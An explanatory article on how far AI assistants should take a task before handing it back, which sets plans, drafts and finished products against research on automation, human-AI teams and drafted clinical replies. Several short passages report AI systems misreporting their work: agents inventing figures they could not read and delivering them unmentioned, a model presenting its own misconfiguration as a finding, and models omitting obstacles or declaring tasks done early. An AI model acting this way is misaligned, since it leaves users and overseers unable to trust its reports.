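# When an AI assistant should return a draft, a plan or a finished product

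## What an assistant can hand back

An AI assistant is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks a person describes in ordinary words. Early assistants answered questions and wrote short passages. Current ones also search the web, edit files and run code, and some work for hours or days without human input. An assistant's stopping point is how far it takes a task before handing it back. It may return a plan describing what it would do, a rough draft of the result, or a finished product that the person can use at once. The stopping point determines how much work remains for the person and how many of the choices within the task the person makes.

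Suppose a small charity runs a food bank and an after-school club, and its manager asks an assistant to write a grant proposal to a local foundation. The foundation gives up to £20,000 for work with families. The manager provides only the foundation's guidance and the charity's last annual report.

### Plan, draft and finished product

A plan describes the steps the assistant proposes to take, and the user sees it before the assistant takes them. For the charity, the assistant might explain in ten lines that it will propose the after-school club rather than the food bank, since the guidance favours education; ask for £18,000, mostly to pay a part-time club leader; build the case on the attendance figures in the annual report; and follow the foundation's six headings. The foundation has nothing to read yet. The manager has to judge whether the approach is right, which takes a minute or two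 and some knowledge of the charity. One sentence from the manager, such as "the club already has a funder for next year", can redirect all the work. The manager then has to wait for the full text and read that too. An outline of headings also counts as a plan, since it describes text the assistant has yet to write.

A draft is a version of the result itself, handed over for revision. Here the assistant returns full paragraphs under all six headings, a budget with a gap for the club leader's hourly pay, and a note that the figure of 40 children comes from the annual report and may be out of date. The manager fills the gap, corrects the number, and rewrites the opening to sound like the charity. The draft is already written around the club rather than the food bank, so reversing that choice would mean throwing most of the pages away. But the manager can now see what the choice looks like as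 a proposal, which a ten-line plan could not show.

That second point matters when people do not know exactly what they want until they see a version of it. For *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals to write instructions for a long project twice, once for a human colleague and once for an AI system. They recommend that AI systems produce rough drafts early, to help people discover what the outcome should be. They also suggest a "test run", a trial pass through the whole task to reveal hidden constraints. For the charity, a test run might show that the foundation's online form cuts off every answer at 300 words.

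A finished product is a result the assistant presents as ready to use. The budget adds up and each answer fits its word limit. The manager can check it before sending it, or send it unread. Its wording may match the draft's almost exactly, but the assistant now presents the text as finished and has filled the gaps. To fill in the club leader's pay, the assistant had to find the figure, ask for it or guess, and if it guessed, the manager can't tell from the table.

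### Questions, check-ins and actions

A clarifying question is a request for information that only the person has, such as "Does the club already have funding for next year?" Asking for the foundation's deadline would be a poor question, because the assistant can find it in the guidance. A clarifying question hands back no work, and the manager cannot answer it just by agreeing, as they can with a plan. Assistants often end a plan with a question or two, so that the manager can judge the approach and also supply missing facts or preferences.

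A check-in is a pause to report progress or get a decision before the assistant continues the work. One participant in the study by Petridis and colleagues told the AI to report at least once a day on what it had learned, where it was stuck, what it would do next and whether its thinking had changed, and to get in touch at once if it was uncertain. The participant added these instructions only to the version for the AI, assuming that an AI system left alone would "just steamroll right ahead". A check-in is of little use on a grant proposal that takes a few minutes, but it becomes useful when the assistant spends a day researching forty foundations.

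Acting on the result is a further step. The manager can still change a finished proposal saved in a folder, but once the assistant has submitted it through the foundation's website, the charity has made a request in its own name, with figures it may have to defend. Microsoft's *Decide when Copilot or an agent is the right tool*, guidance for users of its Copilot assistant, lists drafting a first version of an internal update as low-risk and sending a proposal to a customer as high-risk, even when AI has helped to prepare it. It also states that "delegating work to AI doesn't transfer accountability". Delegating work in this sense includes handing over the decisions inside it, and people can easily hand over more decisions than they intended. By asking for a document, the charity's manager also let the assistant choose which of two programmes to put forward.

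Assistants sometimes stop at a point that nobody deliberately chose. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of software developers, quotes one respondent who found that "right now AI sort of just stops" and attributed this to some probabilistic mechanism that determines when to wait for a human reply. Research on automation has long treated the stopping point as something a designer can decide.

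### Degrees of automation

The idea that a machine can take over a task by degrees is decades older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risks of AI systems inside organisations, traces it to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. A single scale of this kind is a poor fit for the grant proposal, because two assistants can each do about half the job and leave the manager with quite different work. One might gather all the evidence and leave the manager to choose a programme and write the proposal. Another might do all the writing after the manager has chosen the programme.

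*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four kinds of function and gives each its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. The functions are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. For the charity, acquiring information means collecting the foundation's criteria and the charity's figures. Analysis means working out how well each programme fits the criteria. The decision is which programme to propose and how much to ask for, and implementation means writing and submitting the proposal.

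These four functions make the differences between the stopping points clearer. An assistant that returns a plan has automated most of the acquisition and analysis and suggested a decision, which the manager still makes. One that returns a draft has also made the decision provisionally and done most of the writing. When it returns a finished product, the decision is almost fully automated unless the manager reopens it, but submitting is still manual. An assistant that also submits the product has automated all four functions.

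The model fits writing imperfectly because it separates choosing an action from carrying it out, and in writing the two happen together. Each paragraph that argues for the after-school club commits the draft further to that choice. This is one reason a draft and a plan are hard to compare on a single scale of "more" or "less" automation.

The model also includes criteria for how far to automate each function. The main criterion is the effect on people's performance, followed by reliability and the harm a bad outcome would do. Parasuraman and colleagues put human performance first because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity" and can create new coordination work. For example, a manager who receives a finished proposal is checking it rather than writing it, and may be better or worse at checking than at writing.

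### Five roles for the person

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) approaches the same question from the user's side. It defines an AI agent as software containing one or more AI models that takes actions in an environment, such as a computer's files and web browser. An agent's autonomy is the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without the user's involvement. Autonomy is therefore separate from ability, since developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one do a simple, well-bounded job on its own.

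They name their five levels after the role left to the user and illustrate each level with the same request, from a user who wants help working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

As an operator, the user plans and conducts the research, and the agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code. As a collaborator, the user receives a plan from the agent and edits it directly. In the worked example, the user gives the agent the reading, keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis, and can take over the agent's share at any time. As a consultant, the user also receives a plan but can only ask the agent to change it. The agent then does most of the work and asks for the user's expertise and preferences, such as which areas of the literature deserve more attention. As an approver, the user hears from the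 agent only when it meets an obstacle, such as a login screen, or needs permission, such as confirmation of a report format it has already picked. As an observer, the user can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

Applied to the grant proposal, the roles line up with the stopping points roughly as follows.

| Role of the person | What the manager does | What the assistant hands back |
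|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and writes, calling on the assistant for pieces | Fragments: a summary, a suggested sentence, a checked sum |
| Collaborator | Edits plan and text directly; keeps some sections | A plan to edit, or a draft to revise |
| Consultant | Comments and requests changes | A plan for comment, then check-ins |
| Approver | Clears obstacles and gives permission | A finished product, awaiting permission to submit |
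| Observer | Watches | A finished product, already submitted |

The match between output and role is inexact in places. A plan appears at four of the five levels, all except operator, so seeing one reveals little about the person's role. At the approver level, the agent shows its plan for transparency and continues without waiting. It stops after presenting a plan only when the person is a collaborator or a consultant. A draft suits the collaborator best, because a consultant may not be able to edit the agent's work directly. A person can also take several roles in one task. The charity's manager might comment on a plan as a consultant, revise the draft as a collaborator, and approve the submission.

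Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an approver who has taken no part in the work may approve whatever arrives, and they leave open how a designer could prevent this. When an assistant returns a finished product and waits for permission, the manager has formal control over the proposal but might not exercise it.

The role names can also mislead. In Feng and colleagues' scale, they always describe the person. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, sets this scale beside an earlier one by Morris and colleagues, in which "consultant" and "collaborator" describe the AI. An AI consultant on the Morris scale acts only when a person calls on it, which is close to what Feng and colleagues mean by the user as operator.

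### Effects on the person, and how models learn

People who receive work from an assistant may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or to miss what the machine fails to flag. The manager shows it by sending a proposal with last year's attendance figures, or by overlooking a missing child-protection policy because the assistant didn't flag it. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act uses the term and requires suppliers to deliver high-risk AI systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them stay aware of this tendency.

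Deferral is letting the assistant's preference settle a choice that has more than one defensible answer. In their October 2026 study *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin distinguish it from the usual idea of over-reliance, which assumes a correct answer by which to judge a person's trust excessive. The choice between the club and the food bank has no such answer. If the manager chooses the club because the assistant preferred it, the proposal may contain no errors, and checking it for mistakes would not reveal the deferral.

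Deskilling is the loss of an ability, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work. A manager who has written thirty proposals may get worse at writing them, and a new manager may never learn how. Agency is a person's capacity to make and act on their own decisions. It can shrink while skill stays intact, as when an experienced manager stops choosing what the charity asks for. Cognitive forcing is a design meant to keep people from accepting an output without thinking, by making them answer a question or reason about it first. For example, an assistant could ask the manager which programme fits the foundation better before showing its own choice.

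All of these have to be weighed against user effort, meaning the turns, reading and writing that an exchange requires of the person. Every plan, question and check-in adds to that effort, and so does a bad finished product if the manager has to rework it.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding behaviour that scores well, so the scoring criteria affect when the model tends to stop and hand back its work. If the score measures only the quality of the finished proposal, for instance, asking a useful question raises the score only if it leads to a better proposal. A user simulator is a language model that plays the person during training or testing. Developers can use it to run thousands of exchanges without recruiting thousands of charity managers, provided that it answers questions and revises drafts much as real managers would.

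### Five positions

People who build, study and use assistants disagree about how much of a task an assistant should do before handing it back. Some want a finished product, because the person asked for a result and stopping earlier returns some of the work they hoped to avoid. Others favour a draft, as Microsoft does for much routine writing, with the assistant producing the text and the person revising and approving it. Others want a plan first, like a developer in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) who tells the agent to write no code until the plan has passed review. A fourth group would leave part of the work to the person, out of concern for that person's own abilities. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) describes current systems as "short-sighted collaborators" that supply complete answers to the detriment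 of long-term competence. Still others would decide task by task, weighing the likely benefit of continuing against the harm of being wrong or of interrupting. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz proposed much the same approach in 1999 for software that must choose between acting and asking.

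## The case for finishing the task

The charity's manager asked for a grant proposal because writing one takes most of a day and the manager has a food bank to run. If the assistant returns a plan, three questions and a half-empty budget, the manager still has to do much of the work. People who favour finishing the task usually accept that an assistant should ask about a few things, but they want it to do everything else and return something the manager could send.

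According to OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model takes a similar approach, filling routine gaps from context and asking focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, it can send a question and carry on with whatever doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it continues on sensible assumptions where appropriate, but it waits for the user on consequential decisions. This works only if the assistant can tell routine gaps from consequential ones. In the grant proposal, it would have to recognize that the order of the budget lines is routine but the choice between the club and the food bank is consequential.

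Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, had early access to Astra and tried it on every practical task its writers could think of. The newsletter concluded that Astra belongs to a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers". The comparison implies that such a model can take a job and return it finished, as an engineer would.

### Attention, waiting and second attempts

The argument starts from the person's attention, which is scarcer than the machine's time. A manager can set ten assistants to work in a morning, but can't read ten plans, answer twenty questions and read ten proposals that afternoon. Each question also interrupts the manager's other work, and the manager has to recall the task to answer well.

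Stopping to ask a question can also leave the work idle. OpenAI says Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer software. Suppose the proposal takes as long, the assistant stops after five minutes to ask which programme to put forward, and the manager is in a trustees' meeting until three o'clock. The remaining 35 minutes of work can't start until then. If the assistant had guessed, the manager would have come out of the meeting to a complete proposal, quite possibly for the right programme.

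A wrong guess matters less if a second attempt costs little. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared AI agents with 48 professionals on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The professionals charged $24.79 per task on average. OpenHands, an open-source agent, cost $0.94 or $2.39 depending on which language model it ran on, so ten attempts with the more expensive model would have cost slightly less than one attempt by a person. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. At such prices, the assistant can write one proposal for the club and another for the food bank instead of asking which programme to propose, and the manager can pick between them.

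Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. But the strongest models do far more work per task, which pushes up the price of each task. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 a task in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. Those were hard test problems, and a grant proposal would need much less. Still, a second attempt by the best available model can take most of an hour.

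The larger gap in the argument is the time it takes to read the work. An assistant can produce a second attempt quickly, but that saves the person time only when errors are easy to see. If a manager receives a proposal for the wrong programme and the first line names the after-school club, noticing the mistake takes seconds. If the mistake is an assumption about staffing on page three, the manager may read the whole proposal, ask for a new version and then read that too.

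### When a person's involvement lowers accuracy

In radiology, researchers can carefully test whether human review ever makes machine work worse, because they can score a diagnosis against an expert standard.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI system's estimated probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The history included the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the scan, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had. The standard for a correct answer was the combined judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

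On its own, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions didn't improve their diagnoses on average, even though their estimates moved towards the AI's. Their diagnoses got better when the AI was highly confident and worse when it was uncertain. The predictions also helped when the radiologists were unsure, but did harm when they were sure. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, did improve the radiologists' diagnoses.

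Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own reading, which is the reverse of automation bias. That error alone would have done no harm, because someone who underuses good advice still gains something from it. But they also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, when both came largely from the same X-ray. For example, a faint shadow might make a radiologist suspect pneumonia and also raise the AI's estimate. A radiologist who counts these as two separate signs becomes more confident than one shadow justifies, and may end up further from the truth than without the AI.

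The researchers then worked out who should diagnose each case, weighing accuracy against the cost of a radiologist's time. Most cases went either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few went to a radiologist with AI assistance. Agarwal and colleagues say many more cases would go to assisted radiologists if people learned to combine the two sources correctly.

The finding supports having an AI assistant finish the task only where it is reliable, and do none of the work where it isn't. But it comes from a narrow kind of task, in which an image classifier produced probabilities for diseases that were either present or absent. A panel of specialists couldn't settle in the same way whether the charity should propose the club.

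*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a broader survey that includes some tasks closer to writing. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, all of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Results are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Combinations did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

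| Results included | Combination compared with the better of person or AI alone (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person alone beats AI alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI alone beats person alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In decision tasks people chose from a fixed set of options, and in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The estimated gain for creation tasks comes from only 34 results and could be zero, though the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need human insight with a lot of routine filling-in, which a machine can do. In the grant proposal, choosing the programme is a decision task and writing six sections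 about it is a creation task.

Two of the experiments illustrate the last rows of the table. Both used the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was four points below the AI alone. People classifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

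These experiments appeared in journals and conferences between January 2020 and June 2023, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Hardly any tested the arrangement Agarwal and colleagues recommend, in which the person and the AI do separate parts of the work. The effect sizes may not carry over to current assistants. If the pattern in the last two rows does carry over, a person's corrections will become more likely to do harm on each task where AI overtakes people.

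Later work complicates that picture. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI systems, covering more than 2,100 written patient cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only machines, because doctors and machines made different mistakes, which cancelled out. Human knowledge was valuable in both studies, but the mixed groups combined separate judgements, whereas Agarwal's radiologists saw the AI's answer and adjusted their own. This gives people who favour finishing less reason to leave the manager out, and more reason to collect what the manager knows at the start, in the request or through a question about the club's funding, before letting the assistant complete the work.

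### How good finished work is now

All of this assumes that an assistant can finish the job to a decent standard. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of general ability, but none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

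The models fell short in an earlier round of the same project, from October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools and planning experiments. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt with no human help. The round was therefore a fairly direct test of asking models to return a finished product.

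*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that output from the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, satisfied 65% of the items on the checklists that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. The models did better on well-defined jobs, such as coding and data analysis, than on jobs that called for judgement. Fable 5.1 was asked for a chart in Epoch's style and had many examples to follow, but it included so much information that the chart no longer made its point clear. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models under test could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

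Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks if an employee had submitted it. A 65% score also doesn't mean that a person has only a third of the work left, because the missing items may be the hard ones and somebody has to find them. The one exception was a basic chart-making task, which Epoch dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. People who favour finishing expect delegation to spread this way, one kind of task at a time, as the AI's work on each becomes acceptable.

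The trend supports them. When Scale AI introduced its Remote Labor Index, a test on complete freelance projects, the best agent produced acceptable work for 2.5% of them. Of the failed submissions, 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, including truncated videos and empty folders. We can compare these kinds of failure with those Epoch found, but not the percentages, because the index counts whole projects and Epoch counts checklist items. Anyone who opens an empty folder can see that the job isn't done, but it takes a researcher to see that a finding in a tidy report comes from a faulty setting.

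Newer models continue to improve, according to their developers' figures. Company figures in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) show GPT-6.2 Astra scoring 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that some early users complained that the models got stuck in unproductive loops or declared tasks complete too early. OpenAI responded that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements.

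### Work that only looks complete

Declaring a task complete too early is a small fault if the person notices. Much of the opposition to finished products comes from cases where the person doesn't notice, or doesn't check, and passes the work on.

Researchers at BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab coined the word "workslop" for this. They define it as AI-generated content that "masquerades as good work" but lacks the substance to move a task forward (Fortune, 2025). In a September 2025 BetterUp survey of 1,004 American desk workers, 40% believed they had received workslop in the previous month, and they estimated that it made up 15.4% of all the work they received. Press coverage such as *AI-Generated Workslop Is a $9 Million Productivity Problem, Say Stanford Researchers* (Shibu, 2025) gives the same 40% but a sample of 1,150. A BetterUp scientist told AB magazine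 that employees said they spent nearly two hours dealing with each instance.

The researchers, quoted in Gizmodo, complain mainly that workslop "transfers the effort from creator to receiver". If the charity's manager sends a proposal without reading it, the manager saves a day, but a grants officer at the foundation spends part of a day working out what the charity wants to do. A measure of the manager's satisfaction would not capture the officer's lost time.

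The figures are unreliable because recipients were guessing which work came from AI, irritating documents are easier to remember, and BetterUp sells services to employers worried about this problem. The models of September 2025 were also much weaker than current ones. It is fair to blame the colleague who forwarded the document without reading it, but where the assistant stops affects how easy that is to do. A budget with a guessed figure for the club leader's pay can go to the foundation in seconds, whereas a blank would have to be filled in first.

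Wang and colleagues saw agents fill in missing information this way. One agent had to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet, a task people found trivial. It couldn't read the images, so it invented plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without saying so. Another couldn't extract figures from company reports the user had supplied, so it searched the web for other copies. The researchers suspect that rewarding models in training merely for producing an output may encourage fabrication. Overall, the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% below the professionals'.

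The paper proposes dividing the work instead, and the 68.7% figure often cited with it comes from a demonstration of this. An agent called Manus had failed a data-analysis task because it couldn't find the right files. In a second run, a person found the files and Manus then did the analysis correctly, 68.7% faster than a person working alone. The figure therefore compares speed with that of a human worker on one sort of task. It can't show how much a person's help improves on an agent alone, because the agent alone never finished. It also doesn't show that people should generally take part, since an agent able to find the files would have needed no help.

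The same paper has a more troubling result for whole-task delegation. Participants could use any tools they liked, and some used AI. Those who gave it a single step worked 24.3% faster than people without AI. Those who gave it the entire task were 17.7% slower, partly because they spent so long checking and repairing its output. However, the second group was only roughly three people, since about a quarter of the 48 workers used AI and a quarter of those used it for the whole task. Wang and colleagues add that people who delegated everything tended to have less expertise. Better output would take less time to repair, but the person would still have to check whether it needed repair.

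### A list of assumptions and omissions

Supporters of finishing answer many of these objections by suggesting that the assistant complete the work and attach a short list of what it assumed and left out. For the charity, the assistant might note that it chose the club because the guidance favours education, took the figure of 40 children from last year's report, guessed the club leader's pay at £14 an hour, and found no child-protection policy. The manager can read these four points and see at once what to check. This gives the manager much of the benefit of a plan, along with a usable proposal. If the club already has a funder, the assistant can write another version.

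The arrangement depends on the assistant reporting its own gaps, and progress on that has been uneven. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra about a third as likely as its predecessor to misdescribe its own capabilities. Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

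If instructions can bring out many of the missing warnings, then the models can often recognise an obstacle but don't mention it by default. This helps the supporters' case, because a developer can make a list of warnings a standard part of every finished product. But instructions substantially reduce the omissions without eliminating them, and a manager reading the list can't tell whether a warning is missing.

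Other errors would be missing from the list because the model doesn't recognise them. GPT-6 Astra reported the runs in Epoch's experiment that returned no answer, but described them as a discovery. An honest list of assumptions from the model would probably have left out the faulty limit or mentioned it as an ordinary setting.

Wang and colleagues had a related difficulty when they tried to describe agents' work step by step, so that a person could intervene before an agent invented anything. The descriptions often just repeated the user's instruction. In one case, the description was of an agent writing a program to extract data from five receipts, when the agent was making up five entries. They suggest training agents to disclose such behaviour, or having a separate process compare the instructions with the agent's actions. The second idea seems the safer basis for a list, since it doesn't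 rely on the agent's account.

The list of assumptions can also get too long. A day's research on forty foundations involves hundreds of small ones, and a manager given all of them would skim. The assistant has to pick out the few that matter, which takes the same judgement as deciding which questions to ask before starting. If it treats the choice of programme as a routine detail, it won't ask about it and is unlikely to put it at the top of the list.

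The manager also has to see the list before the assistant submits the proposal. A manager who reads the line about the guessed pay after that only learns what the charity has already promised.

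## The case for returning a draft

A list of assumptions is easy to skip when the proposal under it looks ready to send. People who prefer a draft want the assistant to stop sooner, leaving the club leader's pay blank and the opening rough, so that the manager has to work on the text before the foundation sees it. They also expect the manager to learn from the draft, because people often can't say what they want until they have something to object to.

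Some faults in a plan appear only when somebody carries it out on the actual material. In the ten-line plan for the charity, the assistant proposed to build the case on attendance figures, and a sensible manager could readily approve that. But three paragraphs about attendance might make the club sound like childcare, when the foundation favours education in its guidance. The assistant also proposed to follow the foundation's six headings. On reading the draft, the manager might discover that two of the headings cover almost the same thing and that the charity has only one good answer for both.

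### Compass and railway tracks

A study by Petridis and colleagues at Google DeepMind shows how much people try to settle in advance when they don't expect to see a draft. Sixteen engineers, researchers and designers with long experience of AI tools each wrote two specifications of a project lasting several months, one for an AI and one for a human colleague. They had 20 minutes for each. The specifications for the AI averaged 346 words, about twice the 175 for the human colleague.

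Petridis and colleagues compare the instructions participants gave a human colleague to a compass, and those they gave an AI to railway tracks. Participants told the colleague the goal and why it mattered, raised some open questions, and trusted the colleague to work out how to proceed. All 16 told the AI exactly what to produce, sometimes specifying a template or a score out of 100, and many also listed the sources it should use or when it had to wait for approval. They expected it to follow instructions literally and miss their purpose. One engineer feared that an AI told to use a database would pick a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would see that the project needed something simpler.

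Guiding a project in advance requires knowing the intended result, and participants admitted that people often don't know it when a project starts. Researchers had seen the same problem in crowdsourcing, where people post jobs online for strangers to do. Petridis and colleagues cite Dow and colleagues, who watched requesters rewrite their instructions after getting wrong answers and called this "understanding through failure". A rough draft lets this failure happen early, when there is little work to redo.

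One proposal is for the AI to choose the kind of rough draft based on what is unclear. For a literature review, it might return a plan in the form of a bulleted list of themes if the scope is in doubt, or one fully written paragraph if the depth and tone are. It could also do a test run, taking just a few papers through every stage, and might find that it can't open a library the person relies on. This lets the person recognise problems that they would have to anticipate if they were writing a complete specification. The AI and the person would also agree beforehand which milestones and uncertainties justify interrupting to check in.

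A test run might have caught the output limit that left 22% of the runs blank in GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment for Epoch. If the blanks fell at random, a test of ten runs would have had about a 92% chance of including at least one blank, and a researcher looking over the ten answers would probably have asked why it was there.

Participants in the study by Petridis and colleagues wrote specifications and talked about them, but no AI system received one. The researchers' proposals are design hypotheses that they have not built or evaluated. The study documents what experienced users at one technology company expected, based on their use of models from GPT-5's generation.

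### How much text to hand over

A draft can be anything from a sentence to a whole document. In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*, Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues (2024) had 131 people each write three short argumentative essays: one without AI, one with suggestions available for the next sentence, and one with suggestions available for the next paragraph. Each time writers pressed a key, GPT-3 gave them up to five suggestions, and they could edit one or dismiss them all. Two raters scored the essays, and the writers rated their own satisfaction and sense of ownership.

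| Change compared with writing alone | Next-sentence help | Next-paragraph help |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (7-point scale) | −0.29 | +0.18 |
| Ownership (20-point scale) | −3.66 | −5.65 |
| Satisfaction (20-point scale) | −2.14 | −1.89 |

In a study by Dhillon and colleagues, AI suggestions of single sentences made essays worse. The researchers suspect that writers lost their thread by stopping to judge each isolated suggestion. Suggestions of whole paragraphs made the essays slightly better and the writing faster. Essays by people who don't write regularly gained 0.53 points, while those by regular writers gained only 0.07. About seven professional writers took part, too few to show whether professionals benefit.

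So an assistant that contributes any text should probably contribute a sizeable piece, at least for an inexperienced writer. But larger pieces also reduced people's sense of ownership more, from about 19 out of 20 when they wrote alone. A manager might feel little ownership of the text and still know every figure in the budget. The loss would matter more if the foundation called to ask why the charity had chosen the club. The longest suggestions were around a hundred words and came from a model several generations old, so we can't infer from the experiment how a manager would feel about six pages from a current one.

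*AToM CoWriter* (Yoshida, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool meant to fit its help to what the writer is doing. It tracks pauses, deletions and cursor movements, and uses a language model to guess whether the writer is setting goals, finding ideas, organising them, putting them into sentences, evaluating or revising. After 20 seconds without typing, it prepares up to three of fourteen kinds of help and shows a small dot, which the writer can ignore. In an early test, the guesses were right 54% of the time, but always guessing "finding ideas" would have been right about half the time.

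Yoshida and colleagues print the instructions for the tool component that helps with ideas. It should prefer suggestions of one or two sentences, under 200 characters, and make a large rewrite only when the writer explicitly asks. If the writer wants only guidance, it should highlight the problem and leave the text alone. The stories in the trials were to be about 400 characters long, so even a single suggestion near the limit could supply almost half a story.

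In a trial with 11 engineers, this unprompted help raised the writers' ratings of their own expressiveness and caused no significant drop in their sense of ownership. This doesn't contradict Dhillon's result, because Dhillon compared AI help with writing alone, while this trial compared it with prompting an AI through a chat window. With only 11 people, the trial would also have detected only a large drop. One participant liked help with phrasing but felt that unrequested ideas for a theme had invaded "my territory". The charity's manager might likewise be glad of six drafted answers but resent finding that the assistant had already chosen the club.

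### Drafted replies to patients

Doctors have used AI drafts long enough to give some idea of what happens in practice. American patients send their clinics many messages through online portals, and several health systems use software that drafts a reply for the clinician to edit or ignore. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of such drafts, some from live clinics and some from simulations.

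AI-drafted replies to patient messages have saved clinical staff little time. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that 162 clinical staff used 20% of the drafts they were given and spent as long reading and writing as before. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) examined 10,679 replies and found that doctors with drafts spent longer reading, saved no time replying, and sent longer messages. Use was much higher, at 58%, in the Dutch hospital studied in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025), but staff there took about as long to respond with a draft as without one.

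*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports the best result on speed, based on the activity logs of 75 staff at a New York health system. Messages with AI drafts had a 6.76% shorter turnaround time, although staff took slightly more steps to handle them. Staff used 19.4% of the drafts. The software wrote a draft for every incoming message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

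Even decent drafts can fail to save time, because clinicians also read the ones they don't use. A clinician who reads every draft and uses one in five saves time overall only if each used draft saves more than five times as long as it takes to read one. Better drafts would be used more often and save more time per use. In New York, refining the model's instructions raised use from 12% to 20%. Doctors there preferred short drafts, while support staff preferred warmer ones.

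Clinicians often like the drafts. Garcia's participants reported a lower workload and less exhaustion even though their measured time did not fall, perhaps because correcting a reply is less tiring than starting one. Some evidence suggests that drafts also improve replies. In a simulation that Hu and colleagues include, 13 retina specialists assessed answers to common patient questions and rated those from an expert working with GPT-4 higher for quality than those from experts alone or from any of five AI models. This is the result one would hope for when a model drafts most of the text and a specialist applies their judgement to it.

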